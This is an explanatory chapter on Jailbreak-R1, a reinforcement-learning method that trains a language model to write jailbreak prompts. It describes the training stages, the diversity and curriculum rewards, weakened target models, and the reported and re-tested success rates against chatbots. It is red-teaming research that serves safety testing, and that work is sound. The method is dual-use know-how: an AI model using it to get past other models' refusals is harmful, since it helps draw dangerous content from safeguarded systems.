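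## The three training stages of Jailbreak-R1 (June 2025)

Five months after Auto-RT, Guo and colleagues trained an attacker, Jailbreak-R1, in successive stages, combining imitation, a reward for variety and weakened targets. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with 7 billion weights. The attacker receives a harmful request and writes a single message for the target.

Guo and colleagues tried to solve three problems: the base model's lack of knowledge about jailbreaks, its repetition of one successful attack, and sparse reward. These problems make one another worse, because an attacker with little knowledge of jailbreaks rarely succeeds, and when it does, training has only that attack to reinforce.

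| Stage | Form of training | What earns a reward | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | Imitation of about 2,000 examples | – | None |
| Warm-up | Reinforcement learning on about 1,000 requests | Keeping to the request and differing from the rest of the group | None |
| Curriculum | Reinforcement learning on about 5,000 requests | Success, with more for differing from the rest of the group | Three weakened copies, weakest first |

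Both reinforcement learning stages use GRPO with groups of six prompts. Guo and colleagues prefer it to PPO partly because variety is a property of a whole prompt, while PPO's second network estimates the expected reward at each token. GRPO already generates several prompts for the same request, so they can be compared without generating more. Guo and colleagues also credit GRPO with overcoming sparse reward, but it cannot do this without the curriculum.

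### Cold start

Jailbreak-R1 takes its name and its first stage from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to reason by reinforcement learning. Before the reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples, mainly because an earlier version's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. Guo and colleagues use this fine-tuning to teach the attacker about jailbreaks.

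Jailbreak-R1 starts with a large collection of known jailbreaks. It drops very long prompts, which could destabilise training, and prompts that no longer match the harmful request behind them. It then groups the rest by similarity and selects about 2,000 that differ as much as possible, because an attacker trained on many copies of one trick would start reinforcement learning with little variety in its attacks.

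The base model then rewrites the selected prompts. It receives a randomly chosen harmful request and one known jailbreak as an example, and writes a line of reasoning followed by a new attack prompt for that request. Because the example and the request come from different sources, the model has to reuse the example's approach but not its subject. It needs the same skill later in training, when it receives thousands of unfamiliar requests. Finally, Guo and colleagues fine-tune the same base model on these 2,000 results, so that it learns to produce both the reasoning and the prompt from the request alone.

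#### Why the model rewrites the examples

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the attacker on rewritten jailbreaks instead of the originals. They say rewriting removes gaps between the probability distribution of the examples and that of the model.

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability p that a language model gives each token in the examples, by minimising the sum of −log p. A token with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 to this sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 contributes 4.61. Prompts from other sources contain many improbable tokens, including odd spellings and phrases unrelated to why the prompt worked. Fine-tuning makes large corrections for all of them, which can damage the model's existing abilities. If the model wrote the examples itself, most tokens are already fairly probable, so the corrections are smaller.

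In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on ordinary tasks. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on examples of calling software functions, once with the original answers and once with answers the model had rewritten.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After original answers | After rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
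| Calling functions (the trained task) | 19.6% | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| Arithmetic problems | 29.4% | 21.5% | 29.1% |
| Programming | 13.4% | 9.8% | 15.2% |

The model learned the new task about equally well from both sets, but training on the original answers made it lose much of its skill at arithmetic and programming. An attacker has little use for arithmetic, but it must write fluently, follow instructions and adapt a tactic to a new subject, and rewriting the answers should help preserve these abilities.

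Rewriting also has a possible drawback for an attacker, because Yang and colleagues found that it preserved more of the model's safety training. Fine-tuning on arithmetic problems with the original answers reduced the share of safe responses to jailbreak attempts from 88.9% to 54.8%, while fine-tuning on rewritten answers reduced it to 65.6%. This helps a chatbot, but the developer of an attacker wants the model to lose its reluctance to write attacks. The effect may be small in the cold start, where every example shows the model doing the task. A safety-trained model may also tone down the prompts as it rewrites them.

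Guo and colleagues do not report checking whether the rewritten prompts still worked against a target, or comparing their attacker with one trained on the original prompts. By contrast, the attackers trained by imitation in Perez and colleagues' work and in the Auto-RT experiments learned only from attacks that had already worked. Jailbreak-R1's attacker learns what jailbreaks look like during the cold start, but it learns which ones succeed mostly through reinforcement learning.

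#### Reasoning before the attack

In each output, Jailbreak-R1 first analyses the request and plans a strategy, then writes the attack prompt. The target receives only the prompt. GRPO assigns the same advantage to both parts, so a successful prompt also reinforces the reasoning before it.

Guo and colleagues compared attackers with and without this reasoning over increasing numbers of attempts. Asking for reasoning in the attacker's instructions brought no improvement on its own, but after fine-tuning on the imitation examples, reasoning made the attacker considerably more successful. They suggest that reasoning enriches both the plan and its execution, but this does not explain why the instruction alone failed. Before fine-tuning, the attacker may have had too few jailbreak approaches to plan with, or it may have censored itself, as Bullwinkel and colleagues saw reasoning models do. The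 imitation examples would help with either problem, since they supply approaches and show reasoning that ends in an attack.

*MTSA* (2025), a slightly earlier project on multi-turn attacks, used a similar design. It started with a few handwritten examples of each attack method, but an attacker trained only on examples paid too little attention to how the conversation was going. *MTSA* therefore had the attacker assess the exchange so far and think before each message, then fine-tuned it on the results. Jailbreak-R1 has no replies to assess, so it must plan the whole attack from the request.

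It is debatable how much this first stage should teach. The attacker in *PsychJail* (2026), which also works over several messages, learns a set of persuasion tactics and a fixed output format from supervised fine-tuning. Without the format, the training program could not read most early attempts. But the examples are meant to give the attacker no preference among the tactics, because reinforcement learning is supposed to discover which ones work on each target. On this view, imitating jailbreaks with a record of success would give the attacker preferences too early. Jailbreak-R1 partly avoids this because Guo and colleagues choose their examples for variety, but the examples still keep whatever habits the writers of the original jailbreaks had in common.

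### Warm-up

An attacker fresh from the cold start can still lose sight of the request. It may write an elaborate piece of fiction that no longer asks for the harmful information. Guo and colleagues attribute such lapses to the base model's lack of training in jailbreak instructions. They also expect a strict reward for success to do harm at this point, because the attacker would settle on the first trick that worked. The warm-up therefore involves no target. It rewards a prompt for keeping to the request and for differing from the other prompts in its group:

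R_warm = R_consis + R_div

The first term, consistency, is 1 if the prompt asks for the same thing as the original request and 0 otherwise. Guo and colleagues trained a small classifier on a larger model's judgements to assign this score. To score 1, the prompt's request must explicitly include the main things and actions in the original, but it can use synonyms and change background details.

This rule limits the attacks that Jailbreak-R1 can learn. A prompt that hides its subject completely, or asks for it in harmless-looking pieces, fails the check even if it would succeed against the target. The warm-up therefore favours new wordings and settings that leave the request visible. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that safety classifiers can easily detect their method's attacks, and the consistency rule probably contributes to this.

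#### Scoring six prompts

The second term, diversity, depends on how a prompt compares with the others in its group that keep to the request. If there are m such prompts, the one most similar to the others has rank 0 and the least similar has rank m − 1. The score is

R_div = rank / (m − 1)

so it always runs from 0 to 1. A prompt that has left the request gets no diversity score. The formula breaks down when only one prompt keeps to the request, because it then divides by zero, and a working program needs a separate rule for this case.

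The ranking uses the average of two similarity measures. One is Self-BLEU, here averaged over sequences of one to five words. The other compares meaning by adding up the cosines of the angles between a prompt's embedding and those of all the other prompts. A cosine of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

In the following made-up group, prompts A to D keep to the request, and E and F do not. The last column shows the advantage GRPO calculates from the rewards, which have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.77.

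| Prompt | Shared wording | Shared meaning | Average | R_consis | R_div | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 2.40 | 1.40 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.36 | 2.20 | 1.28 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | +0.43 |
| C | 0.16 | 2.10 | 1.13 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.67 | +0.87 |
| D | 0.20 | 1.50 | 0.85 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | +1.30 |
| E | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −1.30 |
| F | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −1.30 |

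Training makes D much more likely and E and F much less likely. A keeps to the request but resembles the others most, and its reward happens to equal the mean, so its advantage is zero. C shares less wording with the group than D, but D ranks higher because it differs more in meaning. Differences in meaning tend to affect the reward more than differences in wording because the formula adds up the cosines but averages the overlap in wording.

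A prompt that keeps to the request always earns more than one that strays from it, since even the least original prompt that keeps to it earns 1 and even the most original one that strays earns 0. Once the attacker has improved enough that all six prompts keep to the request, only variety affects their relative rewards. The rewards are then 1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 and 2, with a mean of 1.5, which gives the least original prompt an advantage of −1.46 and the most original an advantage of +1.46.

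The warm-up also discourages refusals. A refusal doesn't keep to the request, so it should earn 0, less than any prompt that does. Training therefore penalizes a refusal whenever at least one of the other five prompts passes the check, no matter how strong the eventual target is.

Two settings give the attacker more freedom in this stage than in the next. The KL penalty has a weight of 0.01, a quarter of its later value. The sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of the text, is 1.2 instead of 1.0. A token that is four times as likely as another at 1.0 is only about 3.2 times as likely at 1.2.

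#### Why diversity is a rank

Guo and colleagues use ranks instead of adding a similarity score directly to the reward. They do not explain this choice at length, but *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that ranks avoid. When two rewards have different scales, adding them can lead training to favour one and neglect the other. For example, if six prompts differ by only 0.02 in similarity, the difference has little effect beside a consistency reward of 1. With another embedding model, the scores might vary enough to outweigh consistency. Ranks always run from 0 to 1, so there is no weight to adjust, whereas Hong and colleagues had to choose weights for their novelty rewards.

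Ranks also guarantee that the rewards in a group differ, and GRPO learns from those differences. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) adds a diversity term for the same reason in a different task.

The disadvantage is that ranking discards the size of the differences. Six near-copies receive the same scores, from 0 to 1, as six prompts with nothing in common. GRPO then reinforces a slightly unusual copy as strongly as a new idea.

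Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, provide a theory for this behaviour. They show that when an output's reward depends on the other outputs in its group, GRPO trains the model to produce outputs that beat the others. An output gains if it lowers the others' rewards, even when this doesn't improve the group as a whole.

Ranked diversity is a contest of this kind. The four scores in the example, 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, add up to 2, and the scores of any four prompts that keep to the request would have the same total. Gao and colleagues prove that a term with a constant total cannot raise the average reward of a group, although it still affects GRPO's updates. GRPO gives such a term K/(K − 1) times its nominal weight in a group of K outputs, or 1.2 times in a group of six. The average reward in the warm-up therefore depends only on how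 many prompts keep to the request, so developers have to measure variety separately.

The contest can still make the attacker more varied. Suppose five of six prompts use one trick and the sixth uses another. The sixth resembles the others least, so it gets the highest rank, and GRPO makes its trick more likely. This continues until the two tricks are about equally common and neither is favored. A bonus for the average distance between prompts would not clearly be better, because by Gao and colleagues' formula, GRPO gives such a bonus only (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)) of its proper weight, where K is the group size. That is 40% for groups of six and nothing for pairs. However, their main results are for a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, and they did not test attacker models.

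A more serious limitation is that the ranking compares only six prompts, all for the same request. Unlike Hong and colleagues' method, Jailbreak-R1 keeps no record of earlier prompts, so an attacker that used the same six tricks for every request would score as well as one that invented new tricks each time. Beutel and colleagues' attacker tended to repeat itself in a similar way.

### Curriculum

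The last stage, which Guo and colleagues call enhanced jailbreak, is the first to involve a target. The reward now depends on the judge's verdict:

R_train = 1 + R_div if the attack succeeds, and 0 if it fails.

This stage uses the same diversity score as the warm-up but drops the consistency reward, because the judge already checks the answer against the original request.

#### Rewarding variety only on success

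Jailbreak-R1's formula scores failures differently from a simple sum of success and diversity. Suppose a target gives harmful answers to prompts A and C from the example above and refuses the other four. The table shows each prompt's reward under both formulas, with the advantage in brackets.

| Prompt | R_div | Result | Jailbreak-R1's reward | Simple sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Success | 1.00 (+0.85) | 1.00 (+0.55) |
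| B | 0.33 | Failure | 0 (−0.68) | 0.33 (−0.55) |
| C | 0.67 | Success | 1.67 (+1.86) | 1.67 (+1.64) |
| D | 1.00 | Failure | 0 (−0.68) | 1.00 (+0.55) |
| E | 0 | Failure | 0 (−0.68) | 0 (−1.10) |
| F | 0 | Failure | 0 (−0.68) | 0 (−1.10) |

With a simple sum, D gets as much reward for being unusual as A gets for succeeding, and training makes both more likely. If the target refused all six prompts, the sum would reward only variety, the problem that led Liu and colleagues to keep such terms out of Auto-RT's reward. Jailbreak-R1's formula gives every failure 0, however original, and every success at least 1, so variety affects only how successes compare with each other.

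This prevents the attacker from trading success for variety on a single prompt, but it can still do so on average. A type of prompt that succeeds with probability p and has an average diversity score of d when it succeeds earns an average reward of p(1 + d). A familiar trick that works 60% of the time and always ranks last in diversity earns 0.6. An unusual one that works 35% of the time and always ranks first earns 0.7, so training favors it. Moving from the lowest diversity score to the highest increases the average reward as long as the success rate falls by less than half. Many developers would accept this tradeoff, since finding an unusual weakness is more useful to them than finding another example of a known one.

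The formula amounts to multiplying success, which is 1 or 0, by 1 + R_div. Li and colleagues similarly multiply each answer's quality score by its diversity in their work on ordinary writing and conversation. They counted how many really different answers Llama 3.1 8B gave to the same open-ended prompts. The number fell from 5.28 to 2.08 after training with GRPO on quality alone, but was 5.49 after training on the product, and the answers were also better.

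Gao and colleagues found less encouraging results with a reward closer to Jailbreak-R1's, quality × (1 + 2 × diversity). When they trained a model with 9 billion weights by GRPO, the number of different answers fell from 4.33 to 3.51 with groups of eight and to 2.65 with groups of two. A corrected version of the algorithm, which credits each answer with what it adds to the whole group, kept the number at about 4.55 for both group sizes. The two studies used different models and measured diversity differently during training, and neither ranked diversity. Still, their disagreement suggests that multiplying by diversity does not guarantee variety under GRPO.

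#### From the weakest target to the strongest

Giving no reward for failures also makes the reward sparse again. Guo and colleagues deal with this by making the target easier to attack. They weaken three copies of it by training each on harmful answers for a different amount, and they divide the requests into three parts. The attacker practises on the first part against the weakest copy, on the second against the middle copy and on the third against the strongest. It writes six prompts for each of the roughly 5,000 requests, or about 30,000 attempts in total.

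Early successes are common against the weakest copy, and the diversity score lets the attacker learn even when every prompt in a group succeeds. If the copy complies with 80% of prompts, all six prompts succeed in about 26% of groups. A reward of 1 or 0 would teach the attacker nothing in those groups. In Jailbreak-R1, the six prompts receive rewards between 1 and 2 that depend on their diversity, so the attacker learns to vary its successful prompts while success is easy.

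Each stronger copy then removes the reward for attacks that worked only on a weaker one, whereas Auto-RT rewards such attacks throughout training. Guo and colleagues also expect their arrangement to give a steadier reward and use less compute, since each prompt goes to one target instead of two. They acknowledge that training is still slow and compute-intensive because it needs the target, the classifier and the judge as well as the attacker.

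The curriculum reduces the risk that the attacker learns useless strategies but cannot remove it, because even the strongest of the three targets is a weakened copy and no stage includes the unaltered model. A trick that works on the last copy but not on the original would keep its full reward until the end of training. The method therefore depends on the last copy being similar enough to the original that attacks on the copy also work on the original.

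The timing is also fixed in advance. The attacker moves to a stronger copy of the target after using up one part of the requests, regardless of how often it succeeds. If it has learned too little by then, the next copy may refuse nearly everything, making the reward sparse again. An attacker that learns quickly spends the rest of that part on a target it already breaks easily, and only the diversity score still distinguishes its prompts.

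### Jailbreak-R1-Zero

Guo and colleagues trained a second attacker, Jailbreak-R1-Zero, without the cold start to find out how well a model can learn to write jailbreaks without studying any beforehand. It starts from the same Qwen model and goes through the warm-up and then the curriculum, with all other settings unchanged.

The name follows DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model explored, so they rewarded it only for correct answers and for using the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The same argument could apply to attacker models, since one that has never seen a known jailbreak might look for weaknesses in less familiar places.

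However, the attacker's task is harder than DeepSeek's in two ways. DeepSeek's model could already solve about one competition problem in six before training, so there were correct answers to reinforce from the start. An attacker with no knowledge of jailbreaks may have no successes at all against a well-defended target, so it depends on the weakened copies for its first ones. Jailbreak-R1-Zero also starts from a finished chat model, which may refuse to write attacks, whereas DeepSeek started from a model that had not yet been fine-tuned into a chatbot.

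The warm-up can reduce such refusals, but it cannot replace the examples, because its reward measures only whether a prompt keeps to the request and differs from the others, not whether it is a jailbreak. Six plain rewordings of a harmful request would pass the consistency check and receive the same rewards as six ingenious attacks. After a cold start, the attacker already tends to write jailbreaks, and the KL penalty helps preserve that tendency. Jailbreak-R1-Zero has only its instructions to indicate what an attack might look like, and it receives no reward for a working one until it trains against the first weakened target.

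Comparing Jailbreak-R1 with Jailbreak-R1-Zero measures the effect of the cold start as a whole. The cold start teaches the attacker known approaches, gives it practice in reasoning before an attack, trains it to use the required output format and makes it willing to do the task. Any of these could explain a difference between the two attackers, and separating their effects would require further versions, such as one fine-tuned only on the format.

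## What Jailbreak-R1 achieved, and later tests of it

Guo and colleagues report that Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 65.19% of harmful requests, averaged over eight targets. Jailbreak-R1-Zero, the version without a cold start, succeeded on 55.87%, and the best rival method on 52.31%. In February 2026 another group ran the released attacker on mostly newer targets, allowing one attempt per request, and measured a success rate of about 20%. The difference in the number of attempts probably explains part of the gap between the two groups' results for Jailbreak-R1, but not all of it.

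### The main test

The test requests came from HarmBench, and HarmBench's classifier served as the judge. Every success rate is a multiple of half a percentage point, which is consistent with a list of 200 requests. Some of these requests may have appeared in training, because the training list also drew on HarmBench. The eight targets, four commercial models and four open ones, are all old by late 2026.

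Guo and colleagues compared their attackers with seven other methods. In two of these, PAIR and TAP, an attacker model repeatedly rewrites its prompt based on the target's answers. AutoDAN-Turbo, the strongest of the seven on average, collects its own strategies as it attacks. The table gives success rates by target. The diversity scores are averaged across the targets, and a higher score means more varied prompts.

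| Target | Jailbreak-R1 | Jailbreak-R1-Zero | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 89.5% | 91.5% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.5% | 76.0% | 82.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.5% | 71.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 65.5% | 53.0% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 62.0% | 53.5% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.5% | 42.0% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.0% | 30.5% | 31.5% |
| Claude 3.5 | 36.0% | 31.0% | 25.0% |
| Reported average | 65.19% | 55.87% | 52.31% |
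| Average diversity | 0.975 | 0.864 | 0.918 |
| Attempts per success | 2.05 | 1.72 | 2.60 |

Jailbreak-R1 beat all seven other methods on every target. Its lead was largest on Llama 3 8B, at 21.5 points over the next best method. It led by only one point on Vicuna-7B, but four of the other methods also passed 80% there, so that model is a poor test for telling good attackers from mediocre ones. The attacker was itself built from Qwen2.5-7B, one of the easiest targets.

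Jailbreak-R1 cannot adjust its message to the target's answer, a limitation Guo and colleagues acknowledge. It still did better than PAIR and TAP, which can make such adjustments. The paper reports no test on a target protected by a safety classifier, although such classifiers easily detect Jailbreak-R1's prompts.

The diversity scores should be read with caution because Jailbreak-R1, unlike most of its rivals, was trained with rewards for what they measure, which is variety in both wording and meaning. These rewards alone were not enough to beat every rival. Jailbreak-R1-Zero had the same rewards, but its prompts were less varied than AutoDAN-Turbo's on all eight targets. Guo and colleagues report that Jailbreak-R1 improved diversity by 40% on average. The table's figures give about the same result if all seven rivals count equally, but the gain over AutoDAN-Turbo, the most varied of them,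 is 6%.

Jailbreak-R1-Zero needed the fewest attempts per success, at 1.72, but it may not be the more efficient attacker. Guo and colleagues stop after five attempts and do not say how they count requests that never succeed. If they leave those out, an attacker that breaks only the easier requests gets a better average than one that also breaks harder requests on the fourth or fifth try. An attacker that relies on one trick would also get a low average, because it would succeed quickly where the trick works and gain little from further attempts where it fails.

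### What each stage changed

The clearest evidence on the cold start comes from comparing Jailbreak-R1 with Jailbreak-R1-Zero, which was trained without it. Jailbreak-R1-Zero's success rate was 9.3 points lower on average. It was 16.5 points lower on both Llama 3 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but 2 points higher on Vicuna-7B. Its attacks were also less varied on every target, which counts against one argument for skipping the cold start, that an attacker unfamiliar with human jailbreaks might explore more widely. Guo and colleagues conclude that without prior knowledge of jailbreaks, reinforcement learning settles on a few attacks that work.

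Jailbreak-R1 also measured the attackers' success and variety after each training stage. The cold start raised both substantially over the base model. Later training generally increased success but reduced variety, even though both later stages reward prompts for being different.

The warm-up mainly reduced the number of attempts per success, which Guo and colleagues attribute to prompts that stay closer to the request. It did not raise the success rate much. A version that skipped the warm-up and went straight from the cold start to the weakened targets produced prompts only slightly less varied than the full system's, even though half of the warm-up's reward is for variety. These results suggest that the warm-up mostly teaches the attacker to stay close to the request.

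Guo and colleagues tested the curriculum by training the attacker, after its warm-up, directly against the unweakened target. The reward did not rise steadily, as it had with the three weakened copies, even though each copy was harder to attack than the one before. This is what one would expect if rewards against the unweakened target were sparse, and it supports using weakened targets to get learning started.

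However, the comparison covers only the reward during training. An attacker practising on a weakened target earns more reward even if it is no better at attacking, and Guo and colleagues do not report how the attacker trained on the original target performed on HarmBench. They also did not compare the sequence of three copies with a single weakened copy, so the benefit of going from easy to hard remains untested. The earlier Auto-RT experiments give better evidence on weakened targets in general, because they measured the trained attackers' success against the original targets.

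### Error margins and inconsistencies

Guo and colleagues report no error bars or repeated training runs. With 200 requests, a success rate near 65% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way from the choice of requests alone. Jailbreak-R1 beats AutoDAN-Turbo on all eight targets, and on most of them by more than that margin. But all eight results come from the same trained attacker, so an unusually good training run would have raised all of them.

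*A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (2026), which tested a different attacker, gives an idea of how much such results can vary. It repeated each test with five random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Against Llama 3.2 1B, the attacker's success rate averaged 32.4% (95% confidence interval 26.5% to 38.2%). Plain harmful requests with no attack averaged 13.75% (1.8% to 25.63%). The study included these requests as a control because earlier work had none. Guo and colleagues have no such control either, so their results do not show how many requests each target would have answered without an attack.

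The lack of error margins matters most in the test of targeted training. Guo and colleagues trained the finished attacker further against Llama 2 7B Chat. Its success rate rose by 3.8% on that model, also rose on Qwen2.5-7B and Vicuna-7B, and fell by 4.3% on Llama 3 8B. They take this as a sign that models have different weaknesses and that developers can adapt the attacker to a particular target. But the two percentages match relative changes, from 65.5% to 68% and from 58.5% to 56%. Each is a difference of 2.5 points, or five of the 200 requests, which could easily be chance.

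Some statements in the paper also don't match its tables. Guo and colleagues write that both of their attackers achieved the highest success and diversity, but AutoDAN-Turbo had a higher success rate than Jailbreak-R1-Zero on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and its attacks were more diverse on every target. They describe Jailbreak-R1-Zero's success rate as marginally lower than the full system's, but the gap is 9 points. In an appendix, they attribute one of Jailbreak-R1-Zero's results to the lack of a warm-up, although the stage it skipped was the cold start.

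The reported averages contain errors too. The eight results for Jailbreak-R1 average 65.31%, so the headline figure is slightly too low. The error is larger for AutoDAN, the genetic algorithm that had competed well with Auto-RT. The summary table lists its average success rate as 22.18%, but Guo and colleagues ran it only on the four open models, where its results average 54.9%. Jailbreak-R1 averaged 75.3% on the same four, so it led by about 20 points, not the 43 in the summary table. Guo and colleagues also claim an average efficiency improvement of 28%, but their own table shows that Jailbreak-R1 needed 20% fewer attempts than the average rival.

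The classifier's verdicts are also somewhat doubtful. In one printed example, the request was for a convincing fake security alert from a bank. Llama 2 answered with a jokey message in slang that ended by asking the reader to follow its writer on social media, and the classifier counted this as a success.

### A re-test on newer models

*SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the released Jailbreak-R1 model as a baseline for its own attacker, which spreads its attacks over several messages. The tests used the sampling temperature in the released code and allowed one attempt per request. Averaged across Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 18.1% of requests from AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On 159 requests from HarmBench, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge, the average was 22.4%.

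The next table gives the HarmBench results for these three targets and two others. The last column counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase, whether or not it was harmful.

| Target | Plain request, HarmBench classifier | Jailbreak-R1, HarmBench classifier | Jailbreak-R1, GPT-4o-mini as judge | Jailbreak-R1, no refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.0% | 30.8% | 18.2% | 81.1% |
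| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.4% | 12.6% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 15.1% | 13.8% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.1% | 15.7% | 15.1% | 53.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | – | 10.7% | 1.3% | 13.8% |

On Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, a single attempt by Jailbreak-R1 succeeded only about 6 percentage points more often than asking directly. The attacker did worst on gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Its success rate there was about 10% on both sets of requests according to the HarmBench classifier, and under 3% according to the stricter judge.

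On the other four models, many attempts failed without an outright refusal, although refusals were still the more common failure on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o. GPT-4.1-mini used no refusal phrase in 58.5% of cases, but the HarmBench classifier found only 15.1% of the answers harmful and relevant. Some of the remaining answers may be refusals in other words, but many are probably harmless replies on a related subject. A judge that accepted more of these replies would report a much higher success rate.

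GPT-4o is the only target that both papers tested. Guo and colleagues report a 62.0% success rate for Jailbreak-R1 against it, while Feng and colleagues report 15.7% with the same requests and classifier. The two groups may have used different versions of the model, since OpenAI has released several under that name. For the smaller open targets, Feng and colleagues cut answers off at 300 tokens, compared with 512 in the original test, which left less room for harmful detail. They also stood to benefit if Jailbreak-R1, their baseline, performed poorly, although they used its published model and code.

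### Does the number of attempts explain the gap?

If each attempt were independent and had an 18% chance of success, an attacker would succeed on 63% of requests within five attempts, which is close to the headline figure of 65.19%. It is unclear from the paper whether the headline figure allows five attempts. The paper sets limits of five and twenty attempts for other measurements, but its definition of the success rate gives no limit.

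Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate estimates an underlying quantity, which researchers have to define by specifying the attacks and what counts as success. The definition also has to include the number of attempts, because without it readers can't tell whether 65.19% and 22.4% estimate the same quantity.

The efficiency figures provide a partial check. If the headline rate does allow five attempts, Jailbreak-R1 failed all five on about 35% of requests, and counting each failure as five attempts would bring its average to at least 2.4 attempts per request. The reported average is 2.05, so it would have to cover successful requests only. If repeated attempts at the same request are independent, that average implies that roughly 30% to 40% of all requests succeeded on the first attempt. This is still above the re-test's 22.4%, but much closer to it than the headline 65%.

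The same calculation gives Jailbreak-R1-Zero a first-attempt rate at least as high as Jailbreak-R1's. If so, the cold start would help only over several attempts, when a more varied attacker can try something new. If the headline rate refers to single attempts, the calculation does not apply, and most of the gap between the two papers remains unexplained.

Feng and colleagues also measured success over repeated attempts, which provides data to check the independence assumption. The table compares their HarmBench results for Jailbreak-R1 with the rates expected if attempts were independent and each had the same chance of success.

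| Attempts allowed | GPT-4.1-mini, measured | GPT-4.1-mini, if independent | Llama 3.1 8B, measured | Llama 3.1 8B, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.6% | 19.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 54.3% | 66.4% | 31.6% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 70.5% | 88.7% | 45.9% | 65.1% |
| 20 | 83.5% | 98.7% | 59.5% | 87.8% |
| 50 | 93.5% | over 99.9% | 76.4% | 99.5% |

The measured success rates rise quickly with more attempts, but always more slowly than they would if the attempts were independent. One explanation is that some requests are much harder than others, so after the easy ones have succeeded, further attempts go to requests with a lower chance of success. The attacker may also repeat an approach that has already failed. Results across targets fit the first explanation. Among the HarmBench prompts that worked on Llama 3.1 8B, 41.2% also worked on GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 15.1% of all the attacker's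 prompts.

The difference can be far greater for other attackers. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) describes Slingshot, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to jailbreak AI agents. On very difficult tasks, it succeeded in 67.0% of single attempts. With ten attempts per task, its success rate rose to only 80.4%, whereas it would have reached nearly 100% if the attempts were independent. The untrained version went from 1.7% to 15.0%, close to what independence predicts. Training had made Slingshot very reliable on most tasks but left it with little chance on the rest, so extra attempts added little.

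The number of attempts explains much of the gap in Jailbreak-R1's results on OpenAI's models. With five attempts, it scored 54.3% on GPT-4.1-mini, not far below the 62.0% that Guo and colleagues report for GPT-4o. The number of attempts explains less on the Llama models, where five attempts gave 31.6% on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with the original 58.5% on Llama 3 8B. The newer Llama may be harder to attack with these prompts, or the shorter answers may have lowered the score.

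The re-test by Feng and colleagues gives two different success rates for a single attempt on Llama 3.1 8B, 21.4% in the main results and 10.0% in the test of repeated attempts, although the requests and judge were the same. The second figure has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. It is also below the 15.7% for plain requests, which would make one attempt by Jailbreak-R1 less effective than no attack. The two figures for GPT-4.1-mini, 15.1% and 19.6%, are close enough to be ordinary variation.

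The results over repeated attempts are the best independent evidence that Jailbreak-R1's attacks are varied. On the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM, a trained attacker that adds a string of text to the request, beat Jailbreak-R1 by 27.9% to 19.6%. Jailbreak-R1 led by 70.5% to 48.0% after ten attempts and by 93.5% to 58.4% after fifty. A method that makes random changes to the text of the request reached 68.0%. On Llama 3.1 8B, ADV-LLM stayed ahead and reached 99.8%, but its developers had trained it on HarmBench requests against the closely related Llama 3 8B.

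The success rates for fifty attempts are probably too high, because the judge's false positives accumulate over the attempts. The same judge scored all the attackers, so their ranking is more reliable than the 93.5% figure.

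## What the training takes from outside data, and attempts to do without it

Jailbreak-R1 learns by trial and error, but most of its training material comes from other people and models. Guo and colleagues use five kinds of outside material.

| Material | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests from six public sets | About 7,000 | The attacker's tasks |
| Jailbreaks from WildTeaming | About 2,000 after filtering | Examples for the cold start |
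| Labels from GPT-4 | About 7,000 | Training the consistency classifier |
| Harmful questions and answers based on AdvBench | 100 | Weakening the copies of the target |
| A judge | – | Deciding which attacks succeed |

About 70% of the requests come from one machine-written set, PKU-SafeRLHF, and only about 10% come from the two sets that people wrote, AdvBench and HarmBench. The attacker therefore trains mostly on the subjects that PKU-SafeRLHF covers.

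WildTeaming (Jiang et al., 2024) collects the tactics people use in real conversations with chatbots and can recombine them into new prompts. The attacker starts out unlikely to use a tactic missing from this collection, and the KL penalty then discourages it from becoming much more likely to do so.

GPT-4's labels carry a different risk, because Guo and colleagues use the classifier trained on them both to filter the WildTeaming prompts and to reward the attacker in the warm-up. If GPT-4 fails to recognise some kind of disguise, the filter removes prompts that use it, and the warm-up penalises the attacker for finding it on its own.

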